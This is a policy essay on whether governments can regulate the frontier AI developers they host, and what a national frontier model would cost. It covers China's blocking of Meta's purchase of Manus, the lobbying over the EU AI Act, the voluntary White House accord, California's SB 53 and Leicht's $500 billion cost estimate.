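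Researchers can leave at any time. Former employees of Meta and Google DeepMind founded Mistral in France, and the US government did not stop them. Redwood Research accepts that individuals can leave, but doubts that they would remember enough to compete with their former companies.

### Threats to leave

Developers have threatened to leave more often than they have left. In May 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, Sam Altman said OpenAI would try to comply but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave. The Act became law, and OpenAI still sells its models in the EU.

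This was a threat to withdraw a product, which is much easier than moving a company. Lancieri and colleagues report that Apple and Meta did withhold their latest AI models from Europe, blaming unpredictable regulation.

An American state is less able than Washington to keep developers from leaving, because export controls cannot stop a company from moving from California to Texas. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California, whose attorney general was examining the company's plan to restructure. OpenAI denied that it planned to leave. It restructured the next month and kept its headquarters in San Francisco.

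Pressure on legislators has been more effective. Technology companies helped persuade California's governor to veto an AI safety bill in 2024 by arguing that it would harm the state in the innovation race. California passed a different law, SB 53, in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic are still based there. Their staying is weak evidence that they would accept a stricter law, because legislators may have made SB 53 milder to avoid another veto.

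If Redwood Research is right, the US government could introduce something like Belfield's regime for large training runs with little risk of losing its developers. Developers could still lobby against it or warn that Chinese rivals would catch up, but they could not credibly threaten to leave. A developer that cannot leave also has no way out if the government treats it unfairly. Anthropic had reason to worry about this in 2026, which strengthens its case for clear legal standards and a right of appeal.

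### How China keeps its AI companies

China relies more on controlling people and the sale of companies. The best-known case involves Manus, an AI agent made by the start-up Butterfly Effect. The company is not a frontier developer, but Chinese state media had praised Manus as a symbol of national innovation.

Butterfly Effect was founded in Beijing in 2022 and raised $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark in May 2025. The US government then investigated Benchmark under its rules on investment in Chinese AI. A source in Anews' *Caught between great powers* (2026), an AFP report, says the company had planned to send only a small team to Singapore, but moved all its operations there because of the investigation. The move was regulatory arbitrage, although the rules were American. The company also laid off dozens of staff in China and blocked Chinese users.

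In December 2025, Meta announced it was buying Manus for a reported $2 billion. China's commerce ministry began investigating in January whether the deal broke its rules on exports and technology transfer. By March, officials had summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing and barred them from leaving China, according to Tech Brew's *No exit from Beijing* (2026).

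In a one-line statement on 27 April, China's main planning agency prohibited the purchase and told the parties to withdraw from it (Chan, Leung and Chan, 2026, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*). Tech Brew found it unclear whether China could block the sale of a company no longer based there. But Butterfly Effect was still registered in China, and two of its founders could not leave. Meta gave way, and Manus announced the separation on 11 August. By early September, Manus was independent again under its original founders (TechNode, 2026, *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses*).

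China has since added general rules. Regulations on outbound investment took effect on 1 July. They let the government review transfers of assets abroad on security grounds and order investors to sell their shares, according to The Jerusalem Post. Since 15 September, ministries have also been able to stop citizens from leaving the country if they have broken technology-export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Song and Guan, writing for the law firm Han Kun, stress that a person's job or employer alone does not justify a ban. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, warns in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that officials can define the offences vaguely and adjust them easily.

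Since earlier in 2026, China has restricted foreign travel for leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, including some who have broken no rule. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, adds that spouses and children of some executives now need approval even for short trips.

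These controls work better on established companies than on people who have not yet started one. Hindustan Times' *China's AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country* describes founders who go to Singapore with little more than an idea, or who choose partners with other nationalities. Contractors in Chengdu do most of the engineering for one company in Singapore, whose managers think it would be worth 10 to 15 times more in America than in China. Several new arrivals gave the travel restrictions on relatives as a reason not to return. So the policy may keep existing companies in China but lead some future founders to start theirs elsewhere.

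China's regulators have little reason to fear that a large developer will move abroad to escape a safety rule. Most democracies could not copy China's methods, because they would have to stop engineers and their families from travelling.

### Offers to Anthropic

Countries that hoped to attract a frontier developer had an unusual opportunity in 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and in March the US government labelled it a supply-chain risk. The mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offering a "stable, proportionate and pro-innovation environment", as City AM's *Sadiq Khan invites Anthropic to move to London* reports. The British government prepared proposals for the company to expand its London office and have a second stock-market listing in Britain.

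In June, after the Fable 5 order, Austria went further and urged the EU to explore hosting the company. *USA åpner opp for Anthropic igjen* (Knudsen, 2026) questioned how realistic this was.

In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, Leicht argued in March against the idea that Europe could attract a frontier developer. Leicht says advocates of a move treat a developer as a group of engineers who might prefer Paris to San Francisco, when it depends on computing power to stay competitive. Anthropic was due to get about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from a single American project, while all the EU's public supercomputers together had about 57,000 AI chips. The ratio of more than seventeen to one is only a rough guide, because the chips differ in power and the count leaves out Anthropic's other computing deals, including one worth $50 billion. The EU's planned AI "gigafactories" would not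 open before 2028.

The other obstacle was Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public, which it wanted to do before OpenAI did. Moving would have meant reassuring investors again and listing on a smaller exchange. Anthropic went public in November, so a move can no longer delay the listing, but its public shareholders would now bear the cost.

Leicht thinks even a symbolic invitation does harm. US officials know that Anthropic cannot leave, so an offer gives the company no bargaining power. If the idea gets enough publicity, Anthropic has to reject it openly to avoid looking disloyal, and more modest cooperation becomes harder. There is little sign of such harm in Britain, where Anthropic expanded its London office in April, but the British government had mostly asked for a larger office, which is close to what Leicht recommends.

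In April, Anthropic had about 200 employees in Britain, 60 of them researchers, according to Mediafax's *Guvernul britanic încearcă să atragă startup-ul AI Anthropic*. OpenAI has said that London will be its largest research centre outside the United States. In October, Anthropic opened an office in Singapore and signed a memorandum with the government on safety and model evaluation. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* that no staff figure was given.

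These offices give the host governments access to some researchers but no authority over the parent company, and Anthropic could move most of its British jobs elsewhere if Britain made demands it disliked. Constantin (2026), in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why*, reports that the American companies are also taking record amounts of office space and squeezing British start-ups.

Leicht would like allied democracies to host a sizeable minority of American developers' computing and business, which they would have to attract step by step. He suggests long-term government contracts, investment from pension funds, fast permits for power and data centres, and low corporate taxes. Canada and European countries might make a joint offer and share the costs and tax revenue. They would need to present the offer to Washington as an investment in American companies and let the US government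 limit what technology could move.

In return, Leicht expects the hosts to gain more secure access to the models and some influence over the market. A group of countries able to switch off a tenth of the world's inference computing could raise prices everywhere, much as oil producers do when they cut supply. Egan's objection that a developer can send users' questions to another country is weaker here, because the other countries would also be short of computing.

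Leicht's plan offers less to a government that wants to host developers in order to regulate them. He says developers should be able to train models under rules at least as liberal as America's, with exceptions from copyright and data-protection law, because otherwise they would open offices abroad but keep the important work in America. The host would therefore give up some of its rules to attract a developer, and would struggle to restore them while the developer could still take its next project elsewhere.

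## Do governments go easier on developers they host?

A country that relaxes its rules to attract a developer may also hesitate to enforce the rules it keeps. Some opponents of onshoring think host countries in general have this problem, because hosting gives a government more power over a developer but also more reasons not to use it.

### Why a host might hold back

Even without lobbying, governments would have some reason to go easier on developers they host. A host state gets a large share of the profits, wages and taxes from a frontier model, while the harm the model might do falls on people everywhere. Suppose Tarnmoor's next launch would bring in 10 billion euros, of which 6 billion would stay in Canada, and cause expected harm of 20 billion, of which 1 billion would fall on Canadians. The world would lose 10 billion on net, but Canada would gain 5 billion, so a Canadian government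 that considered only its own citizens would allow the launch.

Let b be the host's share of the benefits B, and h its share of the expected harm H. A self-interested host allows a launch whenever

bB > hH, which is the same as H/B < b/h

With 60 per cent of the benefits (b = 0.6) and 5 per cent of the harm (h = 0.05), Canada would accept launches that do up to 12 times as much harm as good. A country with 5 per cent of the harm but only 1 per cent of the benefits would make the opposite mistake and block any launch whose benefits were less than five times the harm. The gap narrows if the benefits also include what users abroad gain from the model.

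Industry groups give governments estimates of the cost of strict rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), an American trade group, calculated that overriding state AI laws with a national one would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the figure depends on CCIA's assumptions. A country without developers could make much the same argument, because this revenue would come from wider use of AI, not only from AI developers.

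Fear of losing an AI race applies more specifically to host countries, since a country without a leading developer has no lead to lose. President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Armed forces that rely on a developer's models also want the developer to stay ahead and keep supplying them. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects the new Congress to examine how the US military's relationships with frontier developers have influenced its decisions. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department suggests that this reliance protects a company only while it cooperates.

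A government can also own part of the developer it regulates. If Canada held a tenth of Tarnmoor, and Tarnmoor were worth 100 billion euros, a safety order that cut the company's value by a fifth would cost the Canadian treasury 2 billion euros on paper. France's public investment bank, Bpifrance, has held shares in Mistral since the company's first funding round in 2023. Shares can also increase a state's control. A Chinese state fund bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary in 2021 and gained a board seat.

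### The 2023 dispute over foundation models

The clearest case of governments resisting rules for developers at home comes from the negotiations over the EU AI Act. The original proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, which did not suit a model that people could use for almost anything. In June 2023, after ChatGPT's success, the European Parliament proposed duties for the developers of foundation models, roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose AI models. By then France had Mistral, which was two months old, and Germany had the start-up Aleph Alpha.

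On 10 November, Euractiv reported that French opposition, with German and Italian support, had put the whole law at risk, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The three governments then set out their position in a joint paper, Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They wanted the Act to regulate the uses of AI and "not the technology as such". For foundation models they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", which would have worked as follows:

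- Each developer would publish a model card, a document that describes the model's size, intended use, limits and test results.
- A governance body could check the cards, and would make suspected violations public.
- Nobody would face sanctions at first. Governments could add them later if developers repeatedly broke the code and failed to correct the problem.
- The most capable models would not face a stricter set of rules than the others.

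The companies had been making a similar case. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, compared a foundation model to the programming language C. He argued that criminals can write malware in C, but governments ban the malware, not the language (quoted in Willison, 2023). Aleph Alpha also argued in its lobbying papers that the law should regulate applications, not models, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU.

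The group documents that Mistral and Aleph Alpha had unusually good access to policymakers for such small companies. Mistral, which had 22 employees, met the head of the European Commission's digital department just over two months after its founding. President Macron also hosted its representatives for dinner. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, and its founder attended the cabinet's summer retreat.

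Social Europe reports that Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, ran Mistral's relations with the EU. As a minister in 2022, O said that Europe needed more regulation, even if its rules differed from America's. A year later he helped start an open letter in which 150 companies warned that the EU's AI Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness. Corporate Europe Observatory says that his Mistral shares reportedly earned him 23 million euros, and that French senators criticised his conflict of interest.

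### Did the lobbying change the law?

The three governments lost on their main points, since the final Act has binding duties, fines and a stricter tier for models above its compute threshold. But they did get some concessions, including exceptions for open-source developers. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that negotiators deleted most of the duties the Parliament had proposed, including checks on fundamental rights, and that only GPT-4 was above the threshold at the time. Mensch called the result "perfectly manageable", and Aleph Alpha's founder was also satisfied.

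Both European companies fell below the threshold, but this is poor evidence of favouritism, because they would have fallen below any threshold near the frontier, including Belfield's, which is ten times higher.

There is better evidence that the governments were thinking of their own industries. The joint paper says rules should allow "European players" to emerge, and Macron openly lobbied for exemptions for open-source developers such as Mistral, as *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) notes. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) concludes that the three governments opposed the rules essentially to protect Mistral and Aleph Alpha. It treats the open-source exceptions as evidence that member states try to shape EU law to cost their industries less later.

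The influence of the two companies is harder to establish. Corporate Europe Observatory says their lobbying "tipped the scales", but many larger organisations wanted the same thing. Bitkom and Numeum (2023), the main digital industry associations of Germany and France, asked for an innovation-friendly law in a joint letter in October. CCIA Europe led 15 associations that wanted the law to cover only high-risk uses of the models. American companies were lobbying too, as Corporate Europe Observatory had described in *Byte by byte* (2023). Italy signed the joint paper although it had no developer as prominent as either start-up. Mistral denied lobbying to block regulation, according to TechCrunch.

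So the dispute gives good evidence that the hope of having a national developer makes governments favour lighter rules, but much weaker evidence that these two companies changed the final law. Neither company was at the frontier, so France and Germany showed the leniency that critics expect of host states without gaining any power over a frontier developer. The arguments they made for European companies would also have helped American ones, and the two soon became harder to separate. In February 2024, two months after the deal on the Act, Microsoft announced a 15-million-euro investment in Mistral and a plan to train and distribute Mistral's models on its servers.

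### Washington's voluntary accord

The US hosts most frontier developers, and its government has relied largely on their promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's new term for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary. Earlier that month, Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax", according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

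The accord has four layers. A company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous capabilities and for attempts to hack other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator also assesses it. A committee of independent board members receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The text leaves open whether these steps should later become law.

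This is close to what France, Germany and Italy wanted in 2023, with self-regulation first and binding law perhaps later. The outside auditor improves on a model card the developer writes itself. But the auditor reports to the company's board, so officials might not learn about a serious finding unless the company told them.

No comprehensive federal law has followed. On 2 December, Keith (2026) reported that there was still none in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but with 56 senators they will need four Republican votes to reach the 60 that most bills require, and eleven to override a veto.

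The government can still investigate developers under older laws. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that in October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed both companies for documents about safety incidents and safeguards. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump set up on 4 October. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes the task force as more interested in American industry's lead than in regulation. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, another vice chair is a senior defence official, and the group must report on both AI's risks and the consequences of excessive regulation. Ferguson may prove strict, but he is investigating two companies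 while helping to lead a body concerned with keeping their industry ahead.

Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, has said Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The task force has said that companies must report security incidents. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays an Axios report, found no details on how officials would monitor compliance or punish companies that don't report.

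A dispute over Nvidia, a chipmaker rather than a frontier developer, raises more direct questions about conflicts of interest. After months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell powerful chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his handling of a suspected chip smuggler. His department says it followed proper procedure. Lutnick also signed the letters that restricted and then restored Fable 5, so one official can hold great power over both chips and models.

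### The American states

California is a useful test of the objection because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters there, and the state still passed SB 53. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers.

SB 53 is much milder than SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed a year earlier. SB 1047 would have required developers to undergo outside audits and be able to shut their models down. For violations that caused serious harm, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used for training. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum would have been at least $10 million. SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation, compared with the 600 million euros that Tarnmoor could face under the EU AI Act.

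New York, where none of the four companies has its headquarters, modelled its RAISE Act largely on SB 53 but gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California normally allows 15 days. This fits the idea that hosts are more lenient, although one difference between two laws could have many causes. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that the laws of California, New York, Colorado, Texas and Illinois will remain the baseline for companies.

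The federal government has tried to protect developers from some of these laws. Utah's HB 286 would have required safety plans and incident reports from developers that train models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A House committee approved it without dissent, but in February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. The president had already directed the Justice Department, by executive order, to challenge state AI laws in court. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A host country's lenient national government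 can therefore also limit the choices of places within it that host no developers.

Efforts to block state AI laws have often failed. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on such laws from a budget bill. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although the tech trade group CCIA had asked him to veto it. Eight state attorneys general have also sued OpenAI under consumer protection law, and Florida wants to bar the company from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

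### Hosts and non-hosts compared

| Jurisdiction | Host status | Binding duties on frontier developers | Enforcement by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Hosts most frontier developers | No dedicated law; export controls and consumer law apply | Fable 5 offline for 18 days; FTC subpoenas |
| US states | California hosts several headquarters; most states host none | Safety plans and incident reports in California, and in New York from 2027 | Lawsuits against OpenAI under consumer law |
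| China | Hosts DeepSeek, Alibaba and others | Security assessment and registration for many public services; limits on content | Blocked Meta's purchase of Manus; travel restrictions on staff |
| Britain | Home to Google DeepMind's researchers; the parent company is American | No dedicated law | Voluntary testing |
| European Union | Hosts Mistral, which is behind the frontier | The AI Act | Formal requests for information; no fine announced |

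The contrast between the EU and the US government supports the objection, but China fits it less well. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register before they offer many kinds of generative AI to the public, and their models must respect the state's limits on speech. Yet the rules exempt models that are not offered to the public, and the government softened its draft before the rules took effect, for instance on the accuracy of training data. China is strictest about what threatens the government's control, and the US government was likewise quickest to act when it saw a threat to national security.

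Britain's government said in 2024 that it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, and it has still not introduced a bill. It may not want to burden Google DeepMind, but it also wants American investment and good relations with Washington, which would be reasons to delay even if DeepMind did not exist.

Five jurisdictions are too few to separate the effect of hosting from the effects of their other differences. The EU is also an unusual non-host, because it has a huge market and a long history of regulating technology. Most countries without a frontier developer have no binding rules for frontier models either. American policy has changed a great deal while the developers stayed where they were. President Biden ordered them to report large training runs and President Trump revoked the order, which the change of president explains better than hosting does.

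California and China have both imposed binding rules on developers they host, which rules out the strongest version of the objection, that a host will never do so. We can't tell from these cases what California would have passed if the same companies had been in Texas.

In aviation, where the record is longer, the US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and other countries largely accepted the result. After the aircraft's second fatal crash, on 10 March 2019, China grounded it on 11 March, the EU on 12 March and the United States, Boeing's home, on 13 March. Foreign regulators had relied on a host that was too close to the manufacturer, but once they had reason to doubt it, they could ground the aircraft without waiting for it. The host did correct itself, but the two crashes had killed 346 people by the time Congress tightened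 the certification rules in 2020.

### What closeness can add

Defenders of hosting reply that a regulator needs close contact with developers to understand what it is regulating. Clayton argues for "candid and comprehensive" dialogue that keeps the government informed without holding developers back. But officials who work closely with a company may hope for a job there or come to see its problems from its point of view, and a host government cannot easily get the knowledge it needs without some of this sympathy.

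Incidents can also create political pressure at home. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten considered it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. House Democrats have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. They are also redrafting a bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would not override stricter state laws.

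This pressure probably doesn't depend on hosting. Australia had no frontier developer when it announced its safety duties after the Medicare breach. Hosting does add pressure from voters who live near data centres, and in November Americans passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict such centres. But many of those voters are worried about electricity bills, and a government could satisfy them without inspecting any models.

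A host can reduce the conflict of interest by giving promotion and regulation to different agencies. The United States did this for nuclear power in 1974, when Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which did both. Australia's Office of AI already has both tasks, though no frontier developer has arrived yet. Limits on what former officials may do are a weaker protection. France's ethics authority had barred Cédric O from lobbying his former government colleagues, but Mistral still reached the president.

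## What would a national frontier model cost, and what would it buy?

A government that cannot attract a frontier developer could pay to create one. The company's headquarters, researchers and training sites would be within the regulator's reach, and it would have no parent company abroad answering to another government. This is the most ambitious form of onshoring and by far the most expensive. Several middle powers have paid for national models, but none has spent nearly as much as an American frontier developer.

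Within days of the Fable 5 order in June, *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimated that reaching the frontier would cost about $500 billion over four years. Leicht doubts that any government will pay this, and writes that readers can take his essay as a plan or as a demonstration of why the plan would never work.

### Leicht's estimate

Leicht thinks no middle power could afford the project alone, so he imagines the EU, Canada and Australia paying for it together. They would set up a single company led by a few well-known researchers, and it might release a frontier model about two years after the project starts.

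| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips and their data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Political support | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Rented computing until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Foreign coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |
| Total | $486–511 billion |

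The $80 billion for political support would go towards cheaper electricity, payments to regions that host data centres, and compensation for people who lose out. Leicht calls it "a package of bribes". He expects that without it, voters would turn against the project before it produces anything.

Chips and data centres make up more than half of the total. At $275–300 billion for 3 million chips, each chip would cost $92,000 to $100,000, including its share of the building. The site would need 5 to 6 gigawatts of power, so the cost would be $46–60 billion per gigawatt. Industry figures are similar. In 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the cost of a gigawatt at $50–60 billion, and OpenAI and its partners announced $500 billion for 10 gigawatts in their Stargate project. Leicht's price is meant to include a premium for inexperienced builders in a crowded market, but it is about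 the same as these figures, so it may be slightly too low.

The number of chips needed is less certain than their price. According to the estimate in Walker's interview with Egan, OpenAI will use about six gigawatts for training alone in 2027. Leicht's project would therefore take four years to build what one American company may use for training next year. If the project needed twice as many chips and nothing else changed, the total cost would rise to between $761 billion and $811 billion.

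Some of the smaller items are easier to check. Leicht says Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent xAI's Colossus cluster. At that rate, $25 billion would rent a similar cluster for 20 months. The $3 billion he allows for electricity would run 5.5 gigawatts for a year at about $62 per megawatt-hour, which is enough only if most of the chips arrive late.

The staff budget looks generous. It includes $40 billion over four years for about 3,000 technical staff, or $3.3 million a year each, because the company could not offer them shares that might rise sharply in value. Leicht also sets aside $10 billion for 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each, but those salaries would total less than $5 billion over the same period.

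Leicht says he is no expert on chips or data centres and claims only that his figures are of the right order of magnitude. If he is right, the project might cost $300 billion or $1 trillion, but not $5 billion. The United States Studies Centre in Sydney forecasts that training a frontier model will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. That figure is much lower because it covers training a single model. A developer also pays for years of experiments, further training after the main run, and the AI agents that do much of its programming.

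Spread over four years, $500 billion is $125 billion a year, which would be about half a per cent of the combined economic output of the EU, Canada and Australia, but about 7 per cent of Australia's alone. Leicht compares the total with Germany's special debt packages. Germany's 500-billion-euro infrastructure fund of 2025 is similar in size, but the government can spend it over twelve years and already knows how to build the bridges and railways it pays for.

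In return, the governments would own a frontier developer and could later sell some of their shares, as they did with the aircraft maker Airbus. They would also have to keep paying. Leicht expects a new model to stay useful as a frontier model for about three months. American developers fund the next model from sales around the world, but the new company would start with almost no customers. Leicht suggests that governments might have to push their own industries to use its models. This could give the company a large market if the models were good, but otherwise every business in the coalition would have worse tools than its American competitors.

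### What governments have bought so far

The British government launched its Sovereign AI programme in April 2026 with £500 million, or about $675 million according to Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026). Leicht's project would cost about 740 times as much. The British programme works like a venture capital fund and spreads its money widely. Its investments include Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs, and Fractile, a chip designer that raised more than £500 million from the government and private investors in November, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*.

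The programme also gives start-ups free time on public supercomputers, up to 1 million GPU-hours each. A GPU-hour is one hour's work by one AI chip. The UK Government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* lists six recipients, including Cosine, which is building what it calls Britain's first sovereign frontier model.

Cosine's *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026) sets out the plan for this model. Cosine has 500,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with about 5,400 chips. The whole machine could supply those hours in less than four days. Leicht's 3 million chips could do the same work in ten minutes, or less because they would be newer.

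The total amount of training can be estimated from the same figure. Each chip can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at its rated maximum, and training runs often achieve about 40 per cent of that:

500,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 ≈ 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP

Lumen Sovereign's training compute is less than a tenth of the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk, and about a thirtieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Belfield's regime for large training runs would not cover it.

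Cosine can work with so little because it plans to "upcycle" a proven design, which means enlarging an existing model and training it further. According to Cosine's *The Sovereign Frontier Model*, the result should have a trillion parameters, of which 49.2 billion are active at any one time. The company does not say where the original model comes from, and the estimate above excludes the computing used to create it.

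Cosine's partners, which include BAE Systems, HSBC and BT, were due to get early access in the last quarter of 2026, with a commercial launch in early 2027. Until outsiders can test the model, "frontier" fits Cosine's ambition better than its budget. Britain could use more computing power. Start-ups asked for more than 67 million GPU-hours in three months, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Leicht's chips would supply that many in less than a day.

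The EU has larger plans. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a 20-billion-euro fund for AI gigafactories, data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Five of them together would have half a million chips, a sixth of Leicht's number. At his price per chip, 20 billion euros would pay for roughly 240,000, so the plan depends on private investors for the rest. Later that year the Commission announced a frontier AI initiative to bring Europe's developers and researchers together. Leicht thinks both are good ideas that the Commission diluted until they were too small to matter.

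In August 2025 South Korea's government chose five teams to compete to build national models, with a budget of about 530 billion won ($390 million) and a target of 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. Regular reviews were to eliminate the weaker teams, and the first, in January 2026, removed two. One was the internet company Naver, whose model contained a component with weights from the Chinese company Alibaba.

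| Programme | Announced money | Computing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leicht's proposal | $500 billion over four years | 3 million chips | None; no government has adopted it |
| UK Sovereign AI | £500 million at launch | Up to 1 million GPU-hours per start-up | Lumen Sovereign due in early 2027 |
| EU gigafactories | 20-billion-euro fund | About 100,000 chips at each site | None expected to open before 2028 |
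| South Korea's competition | About 530 billion won | Shared among the teams | Three of five teams passed the first review |

France, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, India and Switzerland have also funded their own AI. The United States Studies Centre wrote in mid-2026 that none of these countries, nor South Korea, had produced a model that matched the leading American or Chinese ones. This suggests that programmes of a few hundred million or a few billion dollars will not reach the frontier. It doesn't prove that a middle power could not get there, because none of these countries spent enough to find out.

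### Is a model a few months behind worth having?

A fast follower is a developer that stays some months behind the frontier at lower cost. Leicht argues that settling for one makes sense in neither of the futures a government might be preparing for. If the United States keeps its best models to itself and they give it a decisive advantage, a second-best model will not protect anyone. If the United States continues to sell them, other countries would do better to buy them and spend the money on putting them to use.

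He also expects it to get harder for followers to keep up. A follower learns partly by using the leader's models, and can train its own model on their answers, a technique called distillation. It can do neither if companies keep their best models to themselves, while the leader's own programmers would have the help of those models.

Events in 2026 fell between Leicht's two futures. The United States withdrew Fable 5 for 18 days, released GPT-5.6 to approved partners first, and left Australia waiting two months for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. A Sydney bank that lost its coding tools on 12 June could have used a slightly older model until July without needing a national one. Thoughtworks' *Sovereign AI addresses the wrong dependency* describes a team that had done nearly all its coding with Fable 5 and switched within hours to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. A national model would have been necessary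 only if the United States had restricted every American developer at once.

Even then, companies could have downloaded a model. Developers in China and elsewhere publish the weights of capable models, and no government can recall a copy that somebody already has. Estimates from 2026 put the best of these models about four to eight months behind the American frontier. Computer Weekly's *OpenUK calls for a UK version of the Linux Foundation* reports that OpenUK, which represents Britain's open-technology industry, claims that models such as China's Kimi K3 have met the American ones "head-on".

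Defenders of fast followers cite these models as proof that second place is achievable and useful. But the models also weaken the case for spending public money on second place, because a national model would have to be better than one anyone can download for free. A government might still want its own if it feared hidden flaws in a Chinese model, or thought Chinese companies would stop publishing their weights. Ukraine took the cheaper course of building its national model on Gemma, whose weights Google publishes. In a foreword for the Tony Blair Institute, a Ukrainian contributor defines sovereignty as "owning the adaptation layer", meaning control over the further training that fits a model to the country's needs.

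A delay of four months hardly matters for summarising court documents, but it can matter a great deal in cyber security, because attackers may be using the newest models. The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* that governments and companies around the world shut down websites on 22 October after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that much of the web relies on. A defender with an older model might not have found the same flaws in time to repair them.

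The case for national models is stronger where American companies offer little. A group led by University College London has released two models for UK languages, and used machine translation to produce more training text for languages that have too little, according to Generative AI Hub's *UK unveils Sovereign AI collaboration designed for its languages and public services* (2025). Cosine wants to sell to defence companies and banks that must keep their code and data off foreign servers. Its model would run on the customer's own machines with no internet connection. For these customers, a model that is a year behind but runs offline may be more useful than one they are not allowed to use.

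Leicht accepts that fast followers can serve secure uses and be trained on confidential data, and he would encourage them through ordinary economic policy. He objects to a large state project whose best outcome is second place. Lumen Sovereign, at 500,000 GPU-hours, is too small for that objection to apply, as long as its customers do not mistake it for protection against a long American embargo.

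### Other uses for the money

The United States Studies Centre thinks Australia should not try to build a frontier model. It would prefer investment in critical minerals, data centres and specialised training data, where the country has some advantage. It also wants Australia to secure access to American models by lobbying for a system that puts trusted allies first. Britain was reportedly already asking Washington for a list of approved countries. Lobbying would cost almost nothing, but its success depends on an administration that gave its allies no warning of the Fable 5 order.

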